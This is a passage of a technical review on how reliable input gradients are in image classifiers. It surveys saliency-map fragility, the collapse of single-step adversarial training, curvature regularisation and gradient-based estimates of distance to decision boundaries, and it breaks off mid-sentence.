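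Ghorbani and colleagues searched in up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map fastest, and kept every pixel within 8 levels of its original value. One version of the search reduced the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could. Finding these directions requires the Hessian, the rate at which the gradient changes, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they replaced ReLU with a smooth function during the search. The resulting images also changed the maps of the original ReLU network, which confirms that a zero Hessian does not show that the gradient is stable.

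Even randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 levels left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000. Deliberate searches for perturbations changed the saliency map far more. In one example, the network still labelled a picture of a trailer truck the same way, but the most salient area moved to a cloud above the truck.

Random noise changes the maps less than the overlap figure may suggest. In a 224 × 224 image, 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the total, so an overlap of nearly 30% is still well above the 2% expected by chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise disturbed only local patches and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The noise therefore matters less to someone who uses a map to find a region of the image than to someone who reads the values of single pixels.

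Only the part of the gradient's change that lies along the step between the two images contributes to the linearisation error, so a changed map doesn't prove that the first-order prediction fails on that step. The score barely moved in these experiments. But the maps do mislead about larger edits. Suppose someone paints out the same patch in the original image and in its noisy copy. The edited images are still nearly identical, so the network will probably score them similarly, and painting out the patch will have had a similar effect on both. If the two gradients predict very different effects, at least one prediction must be wrong.

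Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the fragility of the network itself. They write that the saliency map correctly measures the sensitivity at each of the two inputs.

They explain the fragility by the number of input dimensions, much as Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples. Take a score S = g(w·x), where g is a curved function. Its gradient is g′(w·x) w. A small step δ changes every entry of the gradient by a relative amount of about

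(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

If each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the d weights are equal in size and w has length 1, w·δ is ε√d. With ε = 8/255, that is about 0.9 for a 784-pixel image and about 12 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The same invisible change per pixel moves the network with the larger input much further along the curve of g.

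The dimension argument explains less than Ghorbani and colleagues claim. In their simple model, every entry of the gradient changes by the same factor. They divide each map by its total, which cancels the factor, so the map does not change. The highlighted area can move only if the network combines at least two weight vectors. If S = g(w₁·x) + g(w₂·x), for example, the gradient is a mixture of w₁ and w₂, and a small change to each pixel can shift the proportions. The dimension argument then applies to those proportions. As it predicts, the attacks worked less well on CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 values, than on ImageNet images, although the two experiments also used different networks.

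### The collapse of single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training is a stricter test of the linear approximation, because one version of it works only while the approximation holds. The method trains a network on inputs altered within a small radius to raise the network's loss. Finding the most damaging alteration usually takes many small gradient steps, recomputing the gradient at each one. A version that needs less computation uses the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which finds the most damaging alteration if the loss gradient is constant within the radius.

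Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed an 18-layer residual network during single-step training on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. To measure local linearity they took the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and at a random point within the radius, averaged over many images. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the network collapsed:

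| CIFAR-10 test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the single-step attack | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy against a multi-step attack | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Average cosine between nearby gradients | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The network had become almost immune to the attack used in training but had no defence against a stronger one. Single-step training tests the loss at only one point near each image, chosen by the gradient. Training can therefore lower the loss by curving the loss surface so that a step along the gradient lands at a harmless point.

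The network before the collapse provides good evidence in favour of the gradient. The average loss under the multi-step attack was never more than 1.05 times the loss under the single-step attack, even though the single step covers a distance of about 1.7. If the activation regions in this network were anywhere near as small as those in the MNIST network, the step crossed a great many of their borders with little harm to the linear approximation.

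Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the cause of a similar collapse in a much smaller network, with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Its output was mostly just below zero, so its ReLU units were off but close to switching, and a little noise turned nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the average cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers couldn't trace the collapse of deep networks to particular filters.

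Further experiments suggest that the loss of linearity causes the collapse. Other researchers had found that starting the attack from a random point postpones the collapse, and they credited the variety of the resulting images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion calculated that a random start mainly shortens the step, to the equivalent of about 7/255 per pixel. When they used a step of 7/255 without the random start, accuracy under a multi-step attack was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step, when training stopped early in each case. Penalising the network for misaligned gradients also prevented the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the training images gives the same protection, and likewise attributes it to better local linearity.

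The collapse depends on the radius and the data set. On CIFAR-10, it did not occur with changes of up to 6/255. On ImageNet, single-step training was stable at 2/255 and 4/255, and the cosine declined gradually.

A cosine of 0.05 is probably not typical of ordinarily trained networks, because ordinary training doesn't reward misleading gradients. But the same architecture, trained on the same data, had cosines of 0.95 and 0.05 within one pass through the data. Someone who knows only a network's type and training data therefore can't tell how far from an input its linear approximation holds.

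### Direct measurements of the linearisation error

The cosine compares directions and ignores lengths, so it does not give the size of the error. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the error itself, for the loss ℓ. Their measure is the largest linearisation error for any change of at most ε per pixel:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

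They searched for the maximum with 50 gradient steps, so the true value may be higher. They trained a 28-layer wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varied the number of steps in the training attack, and measured γ on the training images.

| Steps in the training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a strong attack | Typical size of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
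| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | about 0.1 |

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the gradient's estimate of the loss is off by 0.1, the implied probability is off by about 10%. If it is off by 10, the probability is off by a factor of about 22,000. Yet all five networks classified between 83% and 88% of unaltered images correctly, so accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to whether the linear approximation holds.

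The linear approximation can fail for the loss even when it is exact for the score. For two classes and a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If the margin falls linearly from 5 to −5 over a step, the loss rises by 5, while its gradient at the start predicts a rise of 0.07. The softmax alone produces this error of nearly 5, and it may also explain some of the errors of about 10.

A small error in the loss does not guarantee a small error in the margin either. While the margin stays between 5 and 10, the loss varies by less than 0.007, so the margin of a confident prediction could be very nonlinear with little effect on γ. This matters less for the networks trained with four or more steps, since a strong attack lowered their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, but it would matter for a network with large margins everywhere.

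The cosines that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured are less affected by this problem, because with two classes the softmax does not change the cosine. With ten classes, the softmax can still change the loss gradient's direction somewhat by shifting weight from one incorrect class to another.

Both groups used changes of a few grey levels spread over the whole image. For changes of that size, the linear approximation's error was small in the better networks. Their figures do not cover painting out an object, which changes some pixels by a large part of their range.

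### A theorem about random convolutional networks

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove a more favourable result for random-weight convolutional networks that classify by the sign of their output. With a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step of bounded length flips the sign.

A simplified version of the proof, which replaces the single step by a path that follows the gradient continuously, rests on three facts. Each holds with high probability, for constants a and C that depend on the architecture:

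- The output at the input is at most a in size.
- The gradient there has a length of at least C.
- At every point within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient differs from this one by at most C/3.

The gradient's norm is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout the ball. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

The bound on the change of the gradient is a certificate of the kind discussed under the sceptical view. For any step along the gradient inside the ball, it limits the linearisation error to a third of the predicted change. The ball is also large enough to contain a point where the decision flips, so following the gradient changes these networks' decisions, which did not happen in the two-input example.

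The ball is small compared with an edit to the image. Its radius does not grow with the size of the image, while an image vector's length grows with the square root of the number of values. An image with 150,528 values of size about 1 has a vector of length 388, and blacking out a tenth of it is a step of length 123. If the radius were 1, that step would be more than 100 times longer than the largest step the theorem covers.

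The assumptions exclude most networks people use. The weights must be random, drawn from independent Gaussians, and the depth must stay fixed while the image is large. The number of channels may not grow much from one layer to the next. The activation function must have a continuous second derivative, which rules out ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for it.

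The theorem is compatible with the results on shattered gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues compare gradients at typical pairs of inputs as depth grows, while Daniely and Mehalel fix the depth and consider only inputs close to a given one. In a random five-layer network, the gradients at two unrelated images could have a correlation of 1/32 even though the gradient hardly changes near each image.

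Training is the larger obstacle to using the theorem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found well-aligned gradients before training, with an average cosine of 0.85 in the 18-layer network. They prove that the cosine cannot fall below 0.5 at any radius for networks with one convolutional layer, random weights and very many filters. During single-step training, however, the 18-layer network's cosine rose to 0.95 and then fell to 0.05. Neither proof applies after training because the weights are no longer independent random numbers.

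## Whether training a smoother network makes its gradients reliable

Depending on its training, the same architecture can have a gradient that stays nearly constant around each image or one that changes wildly. Some researchers therefore blame the network's geometry rather than the gradient, and say the solution is to train a network whose output curves less.

### Choosing the map in advance

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that invisible changes to an image can scramble its saliency map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) then chose what the new map would look like. In one example, the altered image's map reads "this explanation was manipulated".

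The attack starts from an image x and a target map hᵗ, usually the map of some other image. Gradient descent then looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation map and g is the list of class outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. As Ghorbani and colleagues had done, the researchers replaced ReLU with a smooth function during the search, in this case softplus:

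softplus_β(z) = log(1 + e^{βz}) / β.

This function is almost identical to ReLU when β is large and bends gradually when β is small. The finished image was tested on the original ReLU network.

Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods on a pretrained VGG-16 network, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each method. The altered photographs produced explanation maps that closely resembled the chosen target maps. No predicted class changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other architectures. Integrated gradients was one of the six methods manipulated, so averaging gradients along a path did not prevent the attack.

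### Why a bent level surface turns the gradient

A level surface is the set of inputs that share one output value. The gradient points in the direction of fastest increase, and it is at right angles to the level surface because moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged. The attack moves the input almost along a level surface while the gradient turns, so the surface must bend sharply along that path.

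The two-input network has such a bend. Its score is 0.9 at both (0.1, 0) and (0.06, 0.21), which are 0.214 apart. The level line through them runs straight up from (0.1, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), then turns by 76 degrees. The gradient changes from (−1, 0) at the first point to (−1, −4) at the second, so the second feature seems irrelevant at the first point but is the more important one at the second, although the score is the same.

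For a softplus network, the researchers prove a bound on this turning. Let n(p) be the gradient at p divided by its length. For two nearby points p and q on the same level surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q) ≤ βC · d(p, q).

Here λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The bound also requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length. The level surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces joined at creases, where the curvature is infinite. Lowering β rounds off the creases and tightens the bound.

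The theorem covers only the gradient's direction, and only at inputs with equal scores. An edit that changes the score moves the input off the level surface, so the bound does not apply. For example, the probability computed by a two-class linear classifier has flat level surfaces, and its gradient always points the same way, but the gradient is hundreds of times longer near the decision boundary than at a very confident prediction.

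### Smoothing only the explanation

The first remedy keeps the trained ReLU network for prediction and computes the gradient from a copy with softplus in place of ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a softplus parameter β of around 1 works well. For manipulated images, lowering β restored the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were less successful.

The obvious objection is that the copy computes a different function from the network in use. The two-input network shows how different it can be at (0.1, 0):

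| Activation | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | (−1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.82 | (−0.71, −0.48) |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.58 | (−0.50, −1.08) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | −1.62 | (−0.12, −1.80) |

With β = 1 the copy chooses class B, so its gradient explains a decision that the deployed network did not make. This value is extreme for a network whose units switch at 0, 0.2 and 0.5, but smoothing can also change the decisions of large networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the activations of trained networks with smoother ones. A ResNet50's accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level, while its gradients became almost perfectly stable. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 67% to 59%. Dombrowski and colleagues had to use larger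 values of β for DenseNet-121 because at smaller values its softplus maps no longer resembled its ReLU maps.

They partly answer this by proving that, for a single ReLU unit, the softplus gradient equals the average of the original gradients over random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. SmoothGrad would give the same average with unlimited samples, so the smoothed gradient describes the deployed function averaged over a neighbourhood. The result carries over to the two-input network because each of its units has a single input feature with a weight of 1. At β = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18. For deeper networks, the researchers report only that the two methods give similar-looking maps. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

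### Smoothing the network itself

A better reply is to train the smooth network and deploy it. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) do this in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They also drop the restriction to level surfaces and rely instead on an upper limit H* on the Hessian's norm. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are informative under this kind of curvature limit.

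The paper bounds H* for a fully connected network in terms of the norms of the weight matrices and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. For softplus, the second derivative is at most β/4. The bound suggests that curvature can be reduced by weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and by a small β. The researchers also directly penalise the squared Hessian norm at the training images. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimate its norm from the product of the Hessian with a random vector. Estimates from a single random vector had an average error of 6%.

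They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, added random noise to the test images, and correlated the saliency maps before and after. These results are for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation between maps | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 | not defined |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 | not defined |
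| Softplus (β = 10), weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| The same with a weak Hessian penalty | 88.2% | 0.73 | 17.7 |
| The same with a penalty 1,000 times stronger | 84.8% | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Stability therefore improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy. Integrated gradients also improved, from 0.53 for the plain ReLU network to 0.82 for the network with the weak penalty.

The correlations may overstate how reliable the gradients are, because the maps sum absolute values over the colour channels. If every entry of the gradient changed sign, the correlation would still be 1, but every first-order prediction would have the opposite sign. The noise was also random, and a deliberate attack would probably have changed the maps more.

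The theoretical bound is far too loose to serve as a certificate. In the softplus network with weight decay and no Hessian penalty, the average weight norm was 11.24. Six fully connected layers with that norm would give a bound of about 10¹³, while the measured average was 92. A small β also guarantees little by itself, because a network can compute exactly the same function with a different β if its weights change to compensate. Dombrowski and colleagues note this in the 2020 paper, but found that training did not compensate in this way.

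### Curvature relative to the gradient

A low Hessian norm did not always mean a stable map in these experiments. A softplus network with very strong weight decay had a norm of 5.4 and a correlation of 0.66, while another with no weight decay and a weak Hessian penalty had a norm of 21.5 and a correlation of 0.73. This is probably because strong weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. For example, dividing a network's output by ten divides both the gradient and the Hessian by ten, so the normalised map stays the same.

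Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore measure the Hessian relative to the gradient. Their normalised curvature is

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

where the numerator is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The function f is the training loss, not a class score. One reason is that adding the same function to every class's score would change the gradients of all the scores but none of the probabilities. The gradients of the loss and of the margin would stay the same.

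If C never exceeds a value c near x, the length of the gradient can grow by a factor of at most e^{cr} over a distance r. It follows that

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ cr·e^{cr}, where r = ‖δ‖.

The linearisation error is then at most ½cr·e^{cr} times the largest first-order prediction for a step of that length. For a step along the gradient, the predicted change therefore has the correct sign if cr is below about 0.85. Srinivas and colleagues also give a simpler bound without the exponential factor, but it fails for f(x) = eˣ, where c = 1 and the error grows exponentially.

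Penalising C directly would be slow, so they limit it layer by layer. For two functions of one variable, f = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + (f₂″/f₂′)·f₁′.

The curvature of the second layer counts in proportion to the slope of the first, so the network needs both gently curved activations and layers that do not stretch their inputs much. The low-curvature network has three components for this purpose:

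- A "centred" softplus, which subtracts log 2/β so that an input of zero gives an output of zero. It approaches the straight line z/2 as β falls to zero, whereas ordinary softplus grows without limit. Each layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values.
- Convolutional and fully connected layers whose weights the network rescales so that they never lengthen a vector.
- A version of batch normalisation with a learned upper limit on how much it can stretch its input, which training also penalises.

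The researchers compared 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100. The last column below is 0.85 divided by the average curvature. The sign would be guaranteed correct within that distance only if the curvature near an image never exceeded the average.

| Training | Accuracy | Average normalised curvature | 0.85 / curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 270.9 | 0.003 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.3% | 69.5 | 0.012 |
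| Penalty on gradient length | 77.2% | 89.5 | 0.010 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 77.3% | 25.3 | 0.034 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 77.4% | 70.4 | 0.012 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 63.8 | 0.013 |

The combined method reduced the network's curvature more than tenfold with almost no loss of accuracy. When Srinivas and colleagues added small random noise to the images, the relative change in this network's gradients was about a tenth of that in the standard network's.

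The special architecture accounts for only part of the reduction in curvature. Softplus with weight decay, a simpler method, gave nearly the same curvature as the low-curvature network trained without the gradient penalty. In a separate test of the components, centred softplus alone gave a curvature of 57.5 and the batch-normalisation limit alone gave 65.8. Rescaling the convolutional weights, which takes the most computation, gave 358.9, which is higher than with standard training.

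### Smoothness from a higher learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose training with a learning rate close to the highest at which training remains stable. This needs no penalty or new architecture, and they call the effect implicit curvature regularisation.

Suppose a network has a single weight θ, and its loss near a minimum is ½hθ². A gradient step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηh)θ, which is closer to the minimum only if h is below 2/η. A higher learning rate lowers this limit, so training can settle only where the loss curves more gently as the weight changes. The paper cites a similar limit of 2/η for networks with many weights.

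The next step carries this limit over to the inputs. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Let u be the gradient of a score with respect to the product Wx. The gradient with respect to W then has length ‖u‖‖x‖, while the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀu, with length at most ‖W‖‖u‖. Hence

‖gradient for x‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖gradient for W‖.

If a score changes little when the weights W change, it must also change little when the input x changes, unless W is large compared with x. The full theorem includes a similar term for every layer, and the researchers assume that the combined factor does not become less favourable as the learning rate rises.

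This argument limits the length of the input gradient, but reliability depends on how fast the gradient changes. For two classes with margin m and probability p for the correct class, the Hessian of the loss −log p is

p(1 − p)·∇m∇mᵀ − (1 − p)·∇²m.

The theory controls the first term, which depends on the margin's gradient, and leaves out the second, which contains the margin's curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues justify this by noting that 1 − p is close to zero for confident predictions, but the first term contains the same factor. They also cite measurements in which terms like the first account for most of the largest curvatures. Even so, the theory only shows that a higher learning rate lowers an upper bound on the curvature, and a network trained at a lower rate might already be well below its own bound.

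The experiments are more convincing than the proof. The researchers trained networks on Imagenette and searched for the small change to each image that most altered the direction of the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability. They measured sensitivity as essentially the distance between the gradients before and after the change, with both scaled to length 1, so it is 0 if the direction stays the same and 2 if it reverses.

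| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |

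A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The higher learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, but the penalty made training roughly four times slower. A high learning rate throughout the transformer made training unstable, so the researchers gave the final classifier a tenth of the rate they used for the rest of the network.

The researchers deliberately kept the lower learning rate well inside the stable range so that every method could train with it, so the large difference on ResNet50 may partly reflect a cautious choice of baseline. The search also took only ten steps per image, and a longer search might find larger turns. All of the networks started from random weights, so the effect on large pretrained models remains an open question.

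### Small disturbances and larger edits

All of these tests use changes much smaller than a typical edit. In the 2020 experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, the strongest noise moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 1.4, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Painting out an 8 × 8 patch moves it about 6.9 if each value changes by half its range. Srinivas and colleagues tested distances of up to 0.1, which is less than half a grey level per value when spread over the whole image. Mehrpanah and colleagues allowed a distance of 1 after rescaling the inputs to a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, changing every value in a 32 × 32 patch by one standard deviation moves the image about 55.

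The 2020 paper also chose noise levels that barely affected accuracy, and the attacks penalise changes in the output. But a person planning an edit usually wants to know about changes that do affect the output.

The researchers set out to stop imperceptible manipulation, for which small distances are the right test. Their bounds also hold at larger distances if the curvature limit does, but they weaken quickly as the distance grows. With the best average curvature in the CIFAR-100 comparison, 25.3, the guarantee of a correct sign would end at a distance of 0.034, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by about nine grey levels. The true range may be much longer, since the bound assumes the worst case at every point, but these experiments do not measure it.

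### Stable gradients that are close to zero

A saturated network can have very stable gradients. In the two-input network, the gradient is (0, 0) at (2, −1) and at every point within a distance of 1.2 of it. The normalised curvature is also zero there. But raising x₂ to just above 0.325 flips the decision.

Normalised curvature can also miss saturation when the gradient is small but not zero. For the sigmoid probability p, normalised curvature is |1 − 2p|, which never exceeds 1. Yet the gradient at log-odds of 8 greatly underestimates how far the probability falls when the log-odds drop to 0. Even with normalised curvature of at most 1, the gradient can grow by a factor of up to e⁸, or about 3,000, over a distance of 8.

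Srinivas and colleagues found that trained networks' loss gradients were on average more than ten times as long at test images as at training images, while the normalised curvature was nearly the same. They regard this similarity as a sign that normalised curvature is a stable property of the model. But it also means that normalised curvature does not reflect a tenfold difference in the size of the first-order prediction.

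Penalties on curvature or gradient length may even encourage saturation, since a constant function minimises both penalties. The network's ordinary training loss prevents it from becoming constant everywhere, but it can still become flat around individual images.

In their discussion of robustness, Srinivas and colleagues argue that a small gradient in a highly curved network can give false reassurance, because the gradient may grow rapidly just beyond the input. Low curvature limits that growth, but the limit soon becomes useless as edits get larger. With a curvature of 25.3, it allows the gradient to grow by a factor of nearly 100 billion over a distance of 1.

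## Whether the gradient points to the nearest decision boundary

For a linear margin, the gradient gives the correct direction and distance to the nearest decision boundary, as the first section showed. In a trained network, both can be wrong.

### Margin divided by gradient length

Let m be the margin at an input x, and let g be the gradient of the margin there. A step of length s against g lowers a linear margin by |g|s, so the margin reaches zero at

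s = m / |g|.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this formula from the distance between x and the plane tangent to the boundary between two classes. The derivation assumes that x is close enough to the boundary for the plane's linear function to match the margin, so the formula is most trustworthy for inputs near a boundary.

With several classes, one estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and takes the smallest. The class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose class B trails by 1 and its margin has a gradient of length 1, while class C trails by 2 and its margin has a gradient of length 5. The estimated distances are 1/1 = 1 for B and 2/5 = 0.4 for C.

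The formula needs the gradient of the margin, but most saliency maps show the gradient of a single class score. For example, the scores f_A = x₁ + x₂ and f_B = x₂ − x₁ tie wherever x₁ = 0, so the boundary normal points along the first feature, and the second feature has no influence on the decision. Yet the gradient of f_A is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees away from the normal and gives both features equal weight. A saliency map can therefore fail to show the direction to the nearest point on the boundary even when the network is linear. The two-input network avoids this problem because its score for class B is always zero.

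### What curvature does to the estimate

Suppose the gradient of the margin changes by at most β per unit of distance. As the section on curvature showed, the linearisation error for a step of length r is then at most βr²/2. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses the same argument for the training loss, with a rate that has to hold only within a small radius of the input. After a step in any direction, the margin is at least

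m − |g|r − βr²/2.

The decision cannot flip while this is positive, so the boundary is no nearer than

r_min = (√(|g|² + 2βm) − |g|) / β.

For a step straight downhill, the margin is at most m − |g|r + βr²/2. If |g|² is at least 2βm, this reaches zero, and the boundary is no farther than

r_max = (|g| − √(|g|² − 2βm)) / β.

If |g|² is smaller than 2βm, the gradient and the curvature bound do not guarantee that a boundary exists. For a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, the linear estimate is always 0.5, but the possible distances depend on β:

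| Curvature bound β | Nearest possible boundary | Farthest possible boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.29 | no limit |
| 100 | 0.12 | no limit |

For example, when β = 10, the margins 1 − 2s − 5s² and 1 − 2s + 5s² have the same value and slope at s = 0. The first reaches zero at s = 0.29, but the second never falls below 0.8, so under it no input receives the other decision.

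For the estimate to be within 10% of the true distance, 2βm/|g|² must be at most about a third. In the example, this means β can be at most 0.66. The condition is hardest to meet when the margin is large and the gradient is small, as with confident predictions in a saturated network.

These limits do not apply across the borders between a ReLU network's activation regions, where the estimate can change abruptly. In the two-input network, the estimate at (0.1, 0) is 0.9, more than twice the true distance. The point (0.06, 0.21) is only 0.214 from there and has the same score, but its gradient is (−1, −4), so the estimate is 0.9/√17, or 0.218. This equals the true distance, because the nearest part of the decision boundary is in the same activation region as the point.

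### Gradient masking

A small gradient makes the decision boundary look far away. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are so small or misleading that gradient-based attacks fail, even though the network misclassifies nearby inputs.

Masking can occur without any change in the decisions. For example, tanh(10m) always has the same sign as the margin m, so replacing m with it leaves every decision and the boundary unchanged. At an input where m was 1 and its gradient had length 2, the new margin is still almost 1, but its gradient has length 0.00000016. The estimated distance to the boundary rises from 0.5 to about 6 million. In single-precision arithmetic, the gradient would usually come out as exactly zero, which would remove the direction too.

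The two-input network also has a masked region. At (0.6, 0.19), the gradient is (0, 0), so the estimated distance to the boundary is infinite, but raising x₂ by 0.135 reaches it.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) gives three conditions that together keep adversarial examples away from an input. The loss at the input must be well below the level at which the network errs, the gradient of the loss must be small, and the error of the first-order approximation must be small throughout the radius of interest. If the third condition fails, misclassified images may lie nearby even when the other two hold.

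The collapse of single-step adversarial training is an example of gradient masking in a trained network, because a single gradient step usually missed nearby misclassified images that a multi-step attack found.

### Why DeepFool repeats the linear step

DeepFool corrects some of the error in the linear estimate by recomputing the gradient after each step. For two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as a form of Newton's method, which finds a zero of a function by repeatedly following its tangent. If the margin at distance s is 1 − 2s + s²/2, the first step goes to s = 0.5, where the margin is still 0.125 and the slope has flattened from −2 to −1.5. The second step goes to 0.583, and the third to 0.586, which is the true distance to three decimal places.

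DeepFool's repeated steps don't help when the first one is too long. For the margin 1 − 2s − 5s², the first step again goes to 0.5, past the boundary at 0.29. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops and reports a distance that is 72% too large.

With many features, DeepFool's search can also drift towards a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest to the original input, because each step heads for the boundary that seems nearest to the current point. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) identifies this as its main weakness and proposes an attack that follows the boundary while staying close to the original input.

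With more than two classes, DeepFool uses a linear approximation at each step to estimate the distance to the boundary with every other class, then moves towards the one that seems nearest. In the experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, it usually changed the label in fewer than three steps. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the length of the change averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the single-step attack. This comparison favours DeepFool, because the single-step attack had to use one step size for all images, chosen so that the network misclassified 90% of them. On four smaller networks, DeepFool also found changes 4–23% shorter than those from a much slower optimisation method.

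The small number of steps suggests these networks' margins were fairly close to linear over such tiny distances. But the comparisons were with other approximate methods, so they do not show how much nearer the true boundary was.

### A direct test on a small network

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared the linear estimate with a direct search for the nearest boundary point. They trained a 12-layer network with smooth activation functions to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10 photographs, using 200 wavelet coefficients per image instead of pixels. For each image, they minimised the distance to a point where the network's two outputs were equal. Such a search can miss the nearest point, but the algorithms they tried almost always gave the same result.

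The linear estimate was usually too small: about half the true distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes a twentieth or less for images farther away. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary instead followed the gradient direction until the outputs tied, the distance was on average 1.06 times the shortest one they had found. For 7% of the images, this path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary.

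The size of the errors in the linear estimate is hard to interpret. A smooth margin is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so the estimate should become accurate for the images closest to the boundary. An error by a factor of two there could come from very sharp curvature in the outputs or from the way the formula was applied. With two classes, for example, the difference between the probabilities is twice the amount by which the larger one exceeds ½. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used softmax outputs, whose saturation would make the estimate too large rather than too small.

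The angle between the gradient direction and the direction of the nearest boundary point tended to grow with distance. This is compatible with the figure of 1.06, because an error in direction adds little to the distance. If the boundary is flat around its nearest point, a path at an angle θ to the shortest one is 1/cos θ times as long, so a factor of 1.06 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. At that angle, the component of the step perpendicular to the shortest path is a third of the step's length. A 6% error in distance is small enough to ignore when measuring robustness, but the corresponding error in direction may give the wrong ranking to someone using the vector to see which features matter.

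### Wang and colleagues' bound on the gap

Wang and colleagues argue in their paper on robust models that a good explanation of a decision should give the normal of the nearest boundary. As the first section noted, the gradient in a ReLU network may be normal only to the extension of another piece of the boundary, or to a line that contains no piece of the boundary, as at (0.1, 0) in the two-input network.

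Their Proposition 1 limits the difference between the gradient g at x and the normal n at the nearest boundary point x′. Suppose that, within a radius that includes x′, the gradient differs from g by at most λ times the distance from x. Then

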